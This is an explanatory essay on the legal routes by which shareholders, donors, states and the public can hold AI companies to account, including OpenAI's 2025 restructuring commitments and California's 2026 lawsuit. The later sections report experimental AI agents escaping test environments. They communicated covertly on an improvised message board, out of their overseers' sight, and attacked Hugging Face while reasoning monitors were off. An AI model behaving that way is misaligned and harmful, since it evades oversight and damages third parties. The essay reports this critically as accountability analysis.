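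Boeing's shareholders used the same argument after the two 737 Max crashes. A judge let their suit proceed in September 2021, relying on internal records the shareholders had already obtained. The directors had treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem, and the plane kept flying until the second crash less than five months later. The case settled for $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety and to appoint an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns.

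The settlement was one of the largest ever in a case of this kind, but it was only about 1% of the more than $20 billion that the crisis cost Boeing, and the directors' insurers paid all of it. In January 2024, less than two years after the court approved the settlement, a panel blew out of a 737 Max in flight because workers hadn't reinstalled four bolts. We can't tell from one company whether these suits make products safer, but Boeing's record doesn't suggest that a better board quickly fixes manufacturing problems.

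### Can an oversight claim reach a lawful AI risk?

Delaware courts have been much less willing to hold directors liable for ordinary business risks. In 2009 a judge dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors, who had failed to foresee the bank's huge losses on subprime mortgages. In 2022 another judge dismissed a suit against directors of SolarWinds, filed after hackers had used the company's software to break into government agencies. The plaintiffs hadn't shown that the directors knowingly let the company break a law or otherwise acted in bad faith. The judge also doubted that directors could be liable for failing to monitor a business risk when the company hadn't broken any law.

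*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* argues that lawsuits by injured users could extend directors' duties. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that harmed a teenage user, with damages of $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. On this argument, such verdicts make product safety a legal risk that boards can't dismiss as ordinary business and must monitor, as Blue Bell's directors should have monitored listeria.

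That is plausible for harms to individual users, which lead to many lawsuits. It works less well for a catastrophe, because nobody can win a verdict over one before it happens. A published safety framework may help more. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so directors who knowingly let a company violate its framework are letting it break the law. Courts treat that as disloyalty, even if the violation is profitable. A company can still change its framework first, but it then has to publish the change and justify it.

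Oversight law could help in the Halden case where an executive cut the pathogen finding from a report. If the board had never arranged to hear about dangerous test results, its position would resemble that of Blue Bell's board. If the board had a sensible system and the executive got around it, the executive would be the better person to sue, since a 2023 Delaware ruling involving McDonald's confirmed that officers have oversight duties too.

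The trillion-dollar gamble is out of reach. Halden's directors paid attention to the risk, and oversight law doesn't tell them what to decide.

### Harm to shareholders' other investments

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, James McRitchie argued that Meta's pursuit of growth damaged society and the wider economy, which reduced the value of its shareholders' other investments. Most investors own shares in many companies, but Mark Zuckerberg's wealth was concentrated in Meta, so he could gain from conduct that made a typical diversified shareholder poorer.

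Judge Laster dismissed the case in 2024. He held that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company, and don't have to protect those shareholders' other investments. One practical reason is that shareholders own different things, so a board can't serve all their portfolios at once. The ruling means that a pension fund can't sue an ordinary company for taking a profitable risk that could harm the banks and power companies the fund also owns.

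### Suing a public benefit corporation

The pension fund has a better argument if the AI company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), because a PBC's directors must weigh the interests of the people it affects, who could include banks and their customers.

Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* sets out this balancing duty and limits it in three ways. First, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit, so a hospital that Halden's model shuts down can't sue under this law. Second, directors satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision is informed and disinterested and isn't one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning shares doesn't by itself make a director conflicted. Third, unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict don't act disloyally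 or in bad faith merely by failing to balance these interests. They therefore usually won't owe damages, and the most a plaintiff can hope for is an order to reconsider or stop.

If Halden were a PBC, this protection wouldn't cover the lease with the chief executive, who had a conflict of interest. It also might not cover a launch the board approved without knowing about the pathogen finding, because the board wasn't properly informed. It would probably cover the trillion-dollar gamble. A shareholder could argue that nobody sensible would accept a $9 billion expected loss to the public for a $1 billion gain, but the directors could reply that they also expected the model to speed up medical research.

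In *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, decided in July 2026, a Delaware court applied the shield to a sale of control. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, needed cash urgently. Two of its lenders offered a $20 million financing that would turn their existing loans into shares and raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, according to *Delaware Chancery* (2026). Other shareholders claimed that the directors should have got a better deal.

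Directors selling control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price they reasonably can. Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that this rule would have obliged Twitter's directors to accept Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). The judge in *Drakes Landing* held that the rule doesn't apply to public benefit corporations (PBCs), and he dismissed the suit because the shareholders couldn't overcome the protection that section 365 gives directors. Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression* notes that he left open whether courts should examine a PBC's sale of control more closely than its other decisions.

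The legal protection covers a board whether it favors mission or profit. According to Variant's *AI Governance*, only four listed Delaware public benefit corporations have faced shareholder suits, and none of those suits was about the balance between mission and profit.

### The ownership threshold

Under Section 367, shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares when they sue. At a listed company, they need only the lesser of 2% of the shares and shares worth $2 million. The section once applied only to derivative suits but now covers every type of action to enforce the requirement.

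If Halden were worth $500 billion and still private, the 2% minimum would be $10 billion. OpenAI was worth about $840 billion after its February 2026 funding round, so the minimum would be nearly $17 billion. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its $83 offering price (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*), so 2% of it would be $30 billion. But because Anthropic is listed, plaintiffs need only $2 million of shares, or about 24,100 shares at that price. Two thousand people holding $1,000 of shares each could qualify together.

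At a private company, the threshold rules out nearly everyone except insiders and large investors. jeanne-s (2026) points out that these shareholders have strong financial reasons not to enforce the mission. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI easily qualifies, but Microsoft would lose money on a delay both as a shareholder and as a supplier. The OpenAI Foundation also qualifies, but it doesn't need to sue because it can replace the directors.

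Anthropic's trust apparently can't sue over the balance, because its one share is a tiny fraction of the total and has no market value. A large, diversified pension fund is a more promising plaintiff. It can easily own $2 million of Anthropic, it bears some of the harm from an accident, and it can sue even if the founders would outvote it. It would have to pay its lawyers without expecting any damages, but $5 million is a small expense for a fund that manages hundreds of billions.

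The fund would also need to learn about a dangerous launch in time to stop it. Delaware's Court of Chancery can hear urgent requests to block a corporate decision within weeks, faster than most courts. That is still too slow if Halden gives its testers two weeks and announces the release only on the day it happens.

### False statements about safety

Securities-fraud law lets some shareholders sue a company that misled them about safety. The main federal rule, Rule 10b-5, covers people who bought or sold shares. They must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, that they relied on the statement, and that they lost money as a result. Someone who already owned shares and kept them can't sue under this rule, and neither can a member of the public.

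Suppose Halden is listed and says that outside testers get eight weeks with every model, when they get two. A newspaper reveals this and the shares fall by 10%. People who bought after the false statement and still held their shares when the news broke have a claim, and because they sue directly, they keep any money they recover. But if investors are pleased that Halden can launch faster than they thought, the shares may rise, and then nobody has a loss to sue over. The law protects investors, so it helps the public only when the lie also costs investors money.

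Whether shareholders can sue over a safety statement depends heavily on its wording. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* describes a suit over Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business. The judge let investors challenge a claim that humans were out of the loop, because remote operators had reportedly stepped in every four or five miles, but dismissed their challenge to statements that the cars were "fully autonomous." Courts also dismissed a suit over Tesla's statements that its technology was "absurdly safe" and that safety was "paramount", because they considered these too vague for investors to rely on.

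Cerence, which makes voice assistants for cars, paid $30 million in 2024 to settle claims that it had overstated how widely customers used its AI. This was the largest reported settlement of an AI securities suit, according to the slides. Apple faces a suit over Siri features that it promised and then delayed. None of these cases concerned catastrophic risk, but a safety claim such as "we give testers eight weeks" is as easy to check as a claim about how often a human took over a self-driving car.

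Companies can respond by avoiding specific statements or by warning about a wide range of risks. Anthropic's share filing contains more than 90 pages of risks, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Shareholders will find it hard to claim that a company hid a danger it described at length. But a warning that something might happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle a suit that accused it of concealing a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network while telling investors that its risks hadn't materially changed.

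People who buy shares in a public offering have a stronger claim. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, they don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them or, usually, that they read the false statement. Gadinis (2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus describes holding back its most capable model until it had adequate safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors." If that statement were materially false and the shares fell below $83 when the truth came out, people who had bought in the offering could sue for the difference.

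Investors in private companies have a harder time suing. Section 11 doesn't cover private sales. When a listed company lies publicly, courts can presume that the lie affected the share price and therefore everyone who paid it, which lets thousands of investors sue as a class. Shares in a private company have no such market price, so each investor generally has to prove that they personally relied on the lie. They also have more trouble proving how much the lie cost them.

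The government can bring its own case when the fraud is serious enough. Nate, a private shopping app, raised $42 million by claiming that AI placed its customers' orders, when contract workers in the Philippines and Romania placed them by hand. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and federal prosecutors brought cases in April 2025. A large investor can also require the company to guarantee specific safety claims in the investment contract. The investor then has to prove only that a claim was false, not that the company meant to deceive.

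### Delaware's new safe harbors

In March 2025, Delaware passed SB 21, a law that made some shareholder suits harder. Lawmakers worried that companies might leave for states friendlier to managers, as Tesla and SpaceX had. SB 21 narrows shareholders' inspection rights and protects deals in which directors, officers or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest.

Before SB 21, Delaware courts would defer to most deals with a controlling shareholder only if both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders had approved them. Under SB 21, either approval is usually enough, though a deal to take the company private still needs both. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) explains that following the procedure protects insiders from damages and from court orders to undo the deal.

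Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder in the power company Clearway Energy, challenged the law in a lawsuit over the company's $117 million purchase from its controlling shareholder. Delaware's supreme court unanimously upheld the law in February 2026. According to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*, the law also applies to earlier deals, except where a case was already pending or complete by February 17, 2025.

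SB 21 wouldn't protect Halden's chief executive, who hid the ownership of the data center, because the law requires the committee to know the important facts. But if a controlling founder disclosed the ownership and two supposedly independent directors approved double the market rent, shareholders might no longer be able to challenge the deal. That would hurt investors. SB 21 makes little difference when a launch endangers the public, because shareholders could rarely challenge such a launch even before the law.

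### Texas and SpaceX

Texas went much further in 2025 with a law called SB 29. Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) explains that the law lets companies require shareholders to own as much as 3% of the shares before bringing a derivative suit. It also allows jury trial waivers and narrows inspection rights.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, adopted the full 3%. Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* puts the cost of that stake at roughly $53 billion at the listing valuation of $1.77 trillion. Deminor has an interest in the subject because it helps investors bring lawsuits, but the arithmetic is right. Pension officials wrote that probably "only Mr. Musk himself" could meet the requirement, and he is the person shareholders would most likely want to sue.

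SpaceX restricts direct suits as well. Lowndes' *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes* reports that SpaceX's bylaws send disputes about how the company is run to the Texas Business Court, with private arbitration as a fallback. Shareholders also give up jury trials and class actions. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026) reads the class-action ban as applying in every forum. An investor who lost $2,000 because of a false statement about xAI's safety testing would have to bring an individual claim, and few lawyers would take one for a share of $2,000.

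SpaceX also requires shareholders to arbitrate federal securities claims. The SEC had long discouraged such terms, but announced in September 2025 that it would no longer hold up a share offering because of them. Shareholders may still challenge SpaceX's terms in court, and some of those terms are untested.

Anthropic probably couldn't copy them while it remains a Delaware company. Delaware law lets a company choose where shareholders sue, but a 2025 amendment appears to require the company to let them sue in at least one court in the state, which would rule out compulsory arbitration. Delaware also has no 3% rule. A move to Texas would need the board's approval, so the directors chosen by the trust could refuse.

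| Type of suit | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX, including xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Derivative suit over self-dealing | One share | One share | 3%, about $53 billion |
| Suit over the balance between profit and the public | 2%, about $17 billion | $2 million, about 24,100 shares | Not available, since SpaceX isn't a PBC |
| Securities-fraud suit | Usually investor by investor | Class action possible | Investor by investor, in arbitration |

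### Do shareholder suits do any good?

Solid evidence supports the complaint that most shareholder suits waste money. In *The Shareholder Suit* (1991), Roberta Romano found that only about half of the settled cases in her sample brought in any money, while the lawyers nearly always received fees. Merger suits later became an even clearer example. *The Shifting Tides of Merger Litigation* (2018), by Matthew Cain and colleagues, describes how shareholders came to challenge more than 90% of large mergers. Most of these cases ended with the company publishing a few extra details and paying the plaintiffs' lawyers. When Delaware judges stopped approving such settlements in 2016, many suits moved to federal courts.

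Even a large recovery may leave investors little better off. The plaintiffs' law firm Labaton reports in *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize* that securities class actions returned $3.7 billion to investors in 2024, compared with $345 million from SEC enforcement. But much of the class action money comes from the companies or from insurance they pay for, so a fund that owns the same stock year after year is partly paying itself, after the lawyers take their share. On this view, the suits' main benefit must be deterring misconduct.

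Economists have tested whether the threat of shareholder suits restrains companies by studying laws that 23 US states adopted between 1989 and 2005. These "universal demand" laws require shareholders to ask the board before every derivative suit, even when they want to sue the directors. Because states acted in different years, researchers could compare companies in states that had just changed the rule with similar companies elsewhere. In *Governance by Litigation* (2019), Ian Appel found that companies responded by adopting more rules that protect managers from shareholders, which suggests that the threat of a suit had been restraining them.

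Chen Lin, Sibo Liu and Gustavo Manso reached a more favorable conclusion about the same laws in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (2021). They found that companies spent more on research and produced more patents, including more influential ones, after the laws passed. Managers who worry less about lawsuits seem more willing to try things that might fail.

Both findings depend on the laws having reduced the number of lawsuits. Dain Donelson and colleagues (2022) checked this in *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks* and found little sign of a reduction. Some of the changes that researchers attributed to weaker shareholder rights may therefore have had other causes.

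If Lin and colleagues are right, easier derivative suits would make AI companies somewhat more cautious. But shareholders sue over experiments that lose them money, so the suits would discourage expensive research that might fail as well as dangerous releases. A derivative suit is a good way to recover $100 million of rent from Halden's chief executive, but to stop a profitable launch, outsiders need a plaintiff who doesn't have to show that shareholders lost anything.

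## When the state, donors or the public can sue

A state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, can sue any company that deceives or endangers the public, without having to show that shareholders lost anything. Voters elect the attorney general in both California and Delaware. When a charity controls the company, the attorney general can also go to court to make the charity's directors pursue its purpose. OpenAI is the only leading AI developer controlled by a charity.

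### Why charity law relies on attorneys general

A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are usually too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue. If someone leaves money to feed the hungry in Ohio, no hungry person there owns a particular share of it. English law therefore let the Crown's attorney general sue on the public's behalf, and American states adopted the rule. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

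Courts mostly refuse to let members of the public sue a charity the way the attorney general can. If anyone could sue, a charity might have to defend dozens of suits over one decision, some demanding opposite things, and pay its lawyers with money meant for its work. But when the attorney general does nothing, usually nobody else can act.

Courts make three narrow exceptions, the first of which sometimes lets directors sue their colleagues. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let a minority of trustees challenge the majority's plan to turn their college into a conventional medical school. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit only on the OpenAI Foundation's board, may not be able to do the same. The Foundation is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's supreme court held in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008) that directors of an ordinary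 company can't sue on its behalf just because they are directors.

Donors traditionally can't sue over how a gift is used once they have made it. A foundation gave the University of Bridgeport about $250,000 for nursing scholarships, and the university later closed its nursing school. Connecticut's highest court ruled in 1997 that the foundation couldn't sue because it hadn't reserved the right to. Some courts have since become more willing to let donors sue. In 2005 a California court let a donor enforce the terms of a $1 million gift for a professorship at UCLA because the terms amounted to a contract.

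The last exception lets people with a special interest sue, meaning members of a small, identifiable group that the charity exists to help. In 1990 a Washington, D.C., court let elderly widows sue over plans to close a home for poor widows. This exception fits OpenAI badly because its charity is meant to benefit all of humanity, so no one has a greater interest in it than anyone else.

### Musk's suit as a donor

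Elon Musk relied on the exception for donors. He gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and left its board in 2018. He sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in a California court in February 2024, dropped that case, and filed a new one in federal court in August. He mainly argued that he had given the money to develop AI for the public's benefit, and that the defendants had used it to build a business that made insiders rich.

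Musk asked for enormous damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. A win could have changed who controlled OpenAI, and it would also have helped xAI, Musk's own AI company.

Musk named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a defendant in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him, citing the constitutional rule that shields states from most suits in federal court (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025). In April 2025 Bonta's office also declined to join Musk's side, saying it didn't see how the suit served the public interest (Mathew, *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2025).

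In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, so the company completed it six months before the trial. OpenAI then argued that Musk couldn't sue even as a donor, because some of his money had reached it through intermediary charities. The judge rejected this in January 2026, reasoning that such a rule would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce. Other judges don't have to follow the decision, but it should help donors who give through intermediaries, as many rich people do.

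The trial began in late April. On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The time limit was three years, which reached back only to August 2021 (Tesla North's *Elon Musk Loses OpenAI Court Battle, Vows to Appeal Verdict*, 2026). OpenAI had argued that any harm came before 2021, according to The American Bazaar. The court found that Musk knew, or should have known, about the move toward profit years before he sued (International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*).

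The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026). No court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders owed Musk a charitable duty or broke it. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He would have to overturn the finding on timing before any court could consider the claims about OpenAI's mission.

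Time limits on lawsuits are reasonable, because memories fade and people need to rely on old decisions, but they suit a sudden theft better than a charity that changes gradually. A donor who sued in 2019, when OpenAI added its for-profit arm, would have been told that investors' returns were capped and that the nonprofit was still in charge. If the donor waited until both had changed, jurors could conclude that the donor should have sued years earlier.

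An attorney general has more time to sue, because California law gives the state ten years to bring a case over the misuse of charitable assets. Stavros Gadinis wrote in Fortune that the trial should have addressed whether OpenAI had wronged the public and not just Musk, and an attorney general can raise that question.

### What OpenAI promised the two states

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with some shares and a grantmaking program but no control over the business. OpenAI dropped the plan under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, who could have gone to court to protect the charity's assets. They let a revised plan proceed in October 2025 in return for the commitments in the restructuring agreements.

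California's version is a signed contract, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection on the condition that OpenAI make very similar promises. The clause numbers below refer to the California memorandum.

| Clauses | What OpenAI agreed to | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 7 | The Foundation appoints the company's directors and must approve changes to its mission, sales of material assets and most new voting stock | The Foundation can give up the special shares that carry these rights |
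| 8 | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | The clause doesn't define those issues |
| 9–11 | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Unpublished documents set out its full powers |
| 13 | The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, without charge | Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board |
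| 15 | Most of the company's directors are independent | The company's board decides who counts as independent |
| 17 | The company publishes a report on its mission at least once a year | The company writes it |
| 18 | Foundation directors meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff meet it every quarter | The state gets no express right to internal records |
| 19, 20 | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, mission or headquarters, and pays for the state's experts | OpenAI doesn't have to give notice of a model release |

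Clause 8 is the most important because it replaces the weak balancing duty of an ordinary public benefit corporation. Under that duty, Halden's directors could refuse two months of testing because it would cost shareholders more than it saved them. OpenAI's directors may not refuse for that reason, since they must ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety issues.

They could still refuse for other reasons. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most work, benefits all of humanity. A director who wants to launch early could argue that a delay would be worse for humanity because it would let a less careful rival get ahead. The argument might be correct, and a judge would find it very hard to tell whether the director believed it or just wanted the revenue.

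The committee has the more concrete power to halt a release even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it, so managers can't overcome an objection by showing that a model passed the company's own tests. Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified at the Musk trial that it had formally requested a delay twice and had delayed other models by asking for more information. He said there had been no pushback.

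This is better evidence that a body with a public mission can slow a launch than anything available about Anthropic's trust. It would be more convincing if OpenAI had disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. Delaying a flagship model for two months would show much more independence than delaying a minor product for three days.

### Who can enforce the promises

Clause 24 lets California take a dispute over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement sets no penalty for a breach, so the court would most likely order OpenAI to do what it promised. Bonta also reserved all his other rights. If OpenAI gave his office false or incomplete information, he might be able to challenge the restructuring itself, because his agreement not to object was conditional on that information being accurate.

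Both attorneys general can also use ordinary charity law against the Foundation's directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), they could step in if those directors kept company directors in office who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. In Delaware, Jennings would sue in the Court of Chancery. In theory, she could ask that court to revoke a corporation's charter for abusing its powers, though no sensible judge would choose that as the first remedy for a company with more than a billion users.

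California's agreement has no expiry date and ends only if both sides consent in writing. A single future attorney general could therefore agree to release OpenAI from it without asking a judge or holding a hearing. The Foundation could also weaken the agreement without ending it by giving up its special shares. The state would presumably get 21 days' notice, since this would change who controls the company, but it would have to sue to stop the Foundation.

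Only the parties can enforce the agreement directly, so users, employees and rival companies have no rights under it. Shareholders might be able to enforce it indirectly, because the company had to write the mission-only rule into its charter and shareholders can normally sue over a breach of the charter. But few investors would pay for a lawsuit to enforce a rule that makes OpenAI ignore their financial interests.

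### How well has OpenAI kept them?

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign led by lawyers from two advocacy groups, checked OpenAI's record against 20 commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five, such as keeping its headquarters in California. It presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because nothing suggested a breach. It rated three "potentially noncompliant": the mission-only rule, the resources for the Foundation and the independence of the company's directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

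OpenAI has since met one of those four by appointing Christiano as a second Foundation-only director. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review.

The doubts about the mission-only rule come mainly from an incident that summer, when OpenAI's experimental AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an improvised message board since May 12. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of its cybersecurity tests but advised that stopping the test "was not required." On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later, and the attack followed. The monitors that read models' reasoning weren't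 running during those tests.

This is strong evidence of carelessness but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke clause 8, which limits what directors may consider. Employees seem to have made these decisions, and outsiders don't know whether any director heard about them. If the safety committee knew in June and let the tests continue, that would be alarming. If nobody told the committee, it needs better information. Even with that information, its power to halt a release wouldn't have helped, because the agents did the damage during testing.

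Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company. The committee consists of part-time directors with other jobs, who can't follow thousands of experiments themselves. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's legal role. His description is still worrying, coming from the chair of a body that is supposed to be able to overrule the company on safety.

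OpenAI presents its own record more favorably, saying that the safety committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack. In August it promised new safeguards and a revised safety framework, and said it would slow some training in the meantime. Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI for this but points out that the framework was supposed to be ready before a model became this dangerous.

The campaign opposed the restructuring, so it isn't neutral, but its own table supports its main complaint that outsiders can't check most of the commitments. OpenAI could answer many of the questions in its first annual report, which was due around the end of October.

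The attorneys general also have reason to examine self-dealing. The *OpenAI Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, which OpenAI signed about two months after the California agreement. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras. The price may have been fair. But if OpenAI overpaid by $1 billion, a charity with 26% of the shares would bear about $260 million of the loss, and the state could sue to protect the charity without owning any stock.

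### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days. Around 700 agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says it realized what had happened only after Hugging Face reported the intrusion.

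California alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI removed safety protections from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment they could escape from. The state also alleges a wider pattern. Xinhua reports that OpenAI told the state's investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

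The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI told customers and the public that it tested models securely and monitored them closely, when it didn't. The state doesn't need to find a shareholder who lost money, a requirement that is the main weakness of securities-fraud suits. It only has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public.

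The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as clean air or an open road. It lets a judge order someone to stop a dangerous activity and pay to clean up after it. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to deal with lead paint in homes, and they later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the state had stretched nuisance law too far.

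OpenAI can argue that an attack on one company didn't interfere with a right that everyone shares. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but hadn't affected its other public models or applications. California answers that the danger continues, because agents that can break into one network can break into many others. That seems to describe the risk correctly, but it's uncertain whether it fits a doctrine that judges developed for smoke and blocked roads.

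California wants court orders to end the practices and remove the danger. It also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents is one violation by each of the two defendants, the total is $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If each of a million Californians who read a misleading statement counts, it is $5 billion. California courts sometimes count in ways that produce large penalties. In 2022, one upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual marketing materials for its pelvic mesh.

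An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money. It could require better isolation and working monitors, and a judge could hold the company in contempt if it disobeyed. But the state sued four months after the attack, and the order could take years more unless the judge grants a temporary one before trial.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is right that models from other laboratories have entered outside systems during tests, but that doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people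 about its precautions.

### Why not sue over the agreement?

California cites two laws on the front page of its complaint, the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. It doesn't cite the law on supervising charities there, and neither claim requires the state to show that OpenAI broke its 2025 agreement.

Bonta had good practical reasons for this choice. The agreement has no penalties. His lawyers would have to show what directors were thinking to prove a breach of clause 8, whereas they can prove deception by comparing OpenAI's public statements with what it did. They could also use a win as a model for suits against other companies. Bonta may also have avoided suing over the agreement because that would draw attention to how little his own deal had achieved. He reserved his rights, so he can still sue over it later.

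Clause 18 promises the state "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, but Bonta still had to serve a subpoena on September 30, and he alleges that OpenAI sent back mostly public material and redacted messages. If so, the right to meet OpenAI's executives every quarter helped the state very little when something went wrong. A better clause would have required OpenAI to report every loss of control within a few days and hand over the records.

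The agreements may still affect the outcome. If the case settles, Bonta could ask for amendments, such as dedicated staff for the safety committee. The Foundation is a defendant and can change the company's board, so a judge's order could reach the people at the top of the structure.

### Companies with no charity above them

Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta have no charity whose directors a state could hold to a mission. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a public purpose, but the company and its shareholders hold the right to enforce it, so an attorney general probably couldn't supervise the trustees the way one supervises the OpenAI Foundation's directors. For these companies, states have to rely on consumer protection and nuisance law, and on safety statutes such as California's SB 53.

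Those laws can still do a lot. Boone counts at least eight other states that were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot. The Florida Attorney General's Office relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, among others. Florida's suit has ten counts, names Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Florida has no agreement with OpenAI and doesn't need one to sue. It could bring most of the same claims against any company with a similar chatbot. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, demanded safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

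A charity makes the biggest difference when a company tells the truth and obeys the law:

| What Halden does | If a charity controls Halden | If no charity does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overpays for the chief executive's data center | The state can sue to protect the charity's money | Shareholders normally have to sue |
| Hides the pathogen finding | The state can investigate the charity's directors, and use consumer law if Halden misled the public | The state can use consumer law if Halden misled the public |
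| Breaks its promise of eight weeks' testing | Consumer law, and possibly the charity's mission | Consumer law |
| Takes the trillion-dollar gamble openly | The state can argue that the charity's directors ignored its mission | The state needs a nuisance claim or a specific safety law |

An agreement is also harder to challenge than a statute, because a company that signed it can't easily claim it is unconstitutional. xAI made that claim in December 2025 about a California law that requires AI companies to disclose their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). A judge refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). But states can rarely get such agreements. California and Delaware had a strong bargaining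 position in 2025 only because OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring.

### Should members of the public be able to sue?

For now, the recourse for members of the public who think the OpenAI Foundation is neglecting its mission is to write to an attorney general, who can ignore them. The advocacy group Public Citizen wrote repeatedly, as it describes in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*.

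Other areas of law give the public more power. Under the federal Clean Water Act, people affected by pollution can sue the polluter if they first give regulators 60 days' notice and the regulators don't act. Any penalties go to the government. In England and Wales, people with an interest in a charity can sue it if the Charity Commission or a judge gives permission. Similarly, California's attorney general can authorize a private person, known as a relator, to sue in the state's name. The relator normally pays the costs, and the attorney general keeps control of the case.

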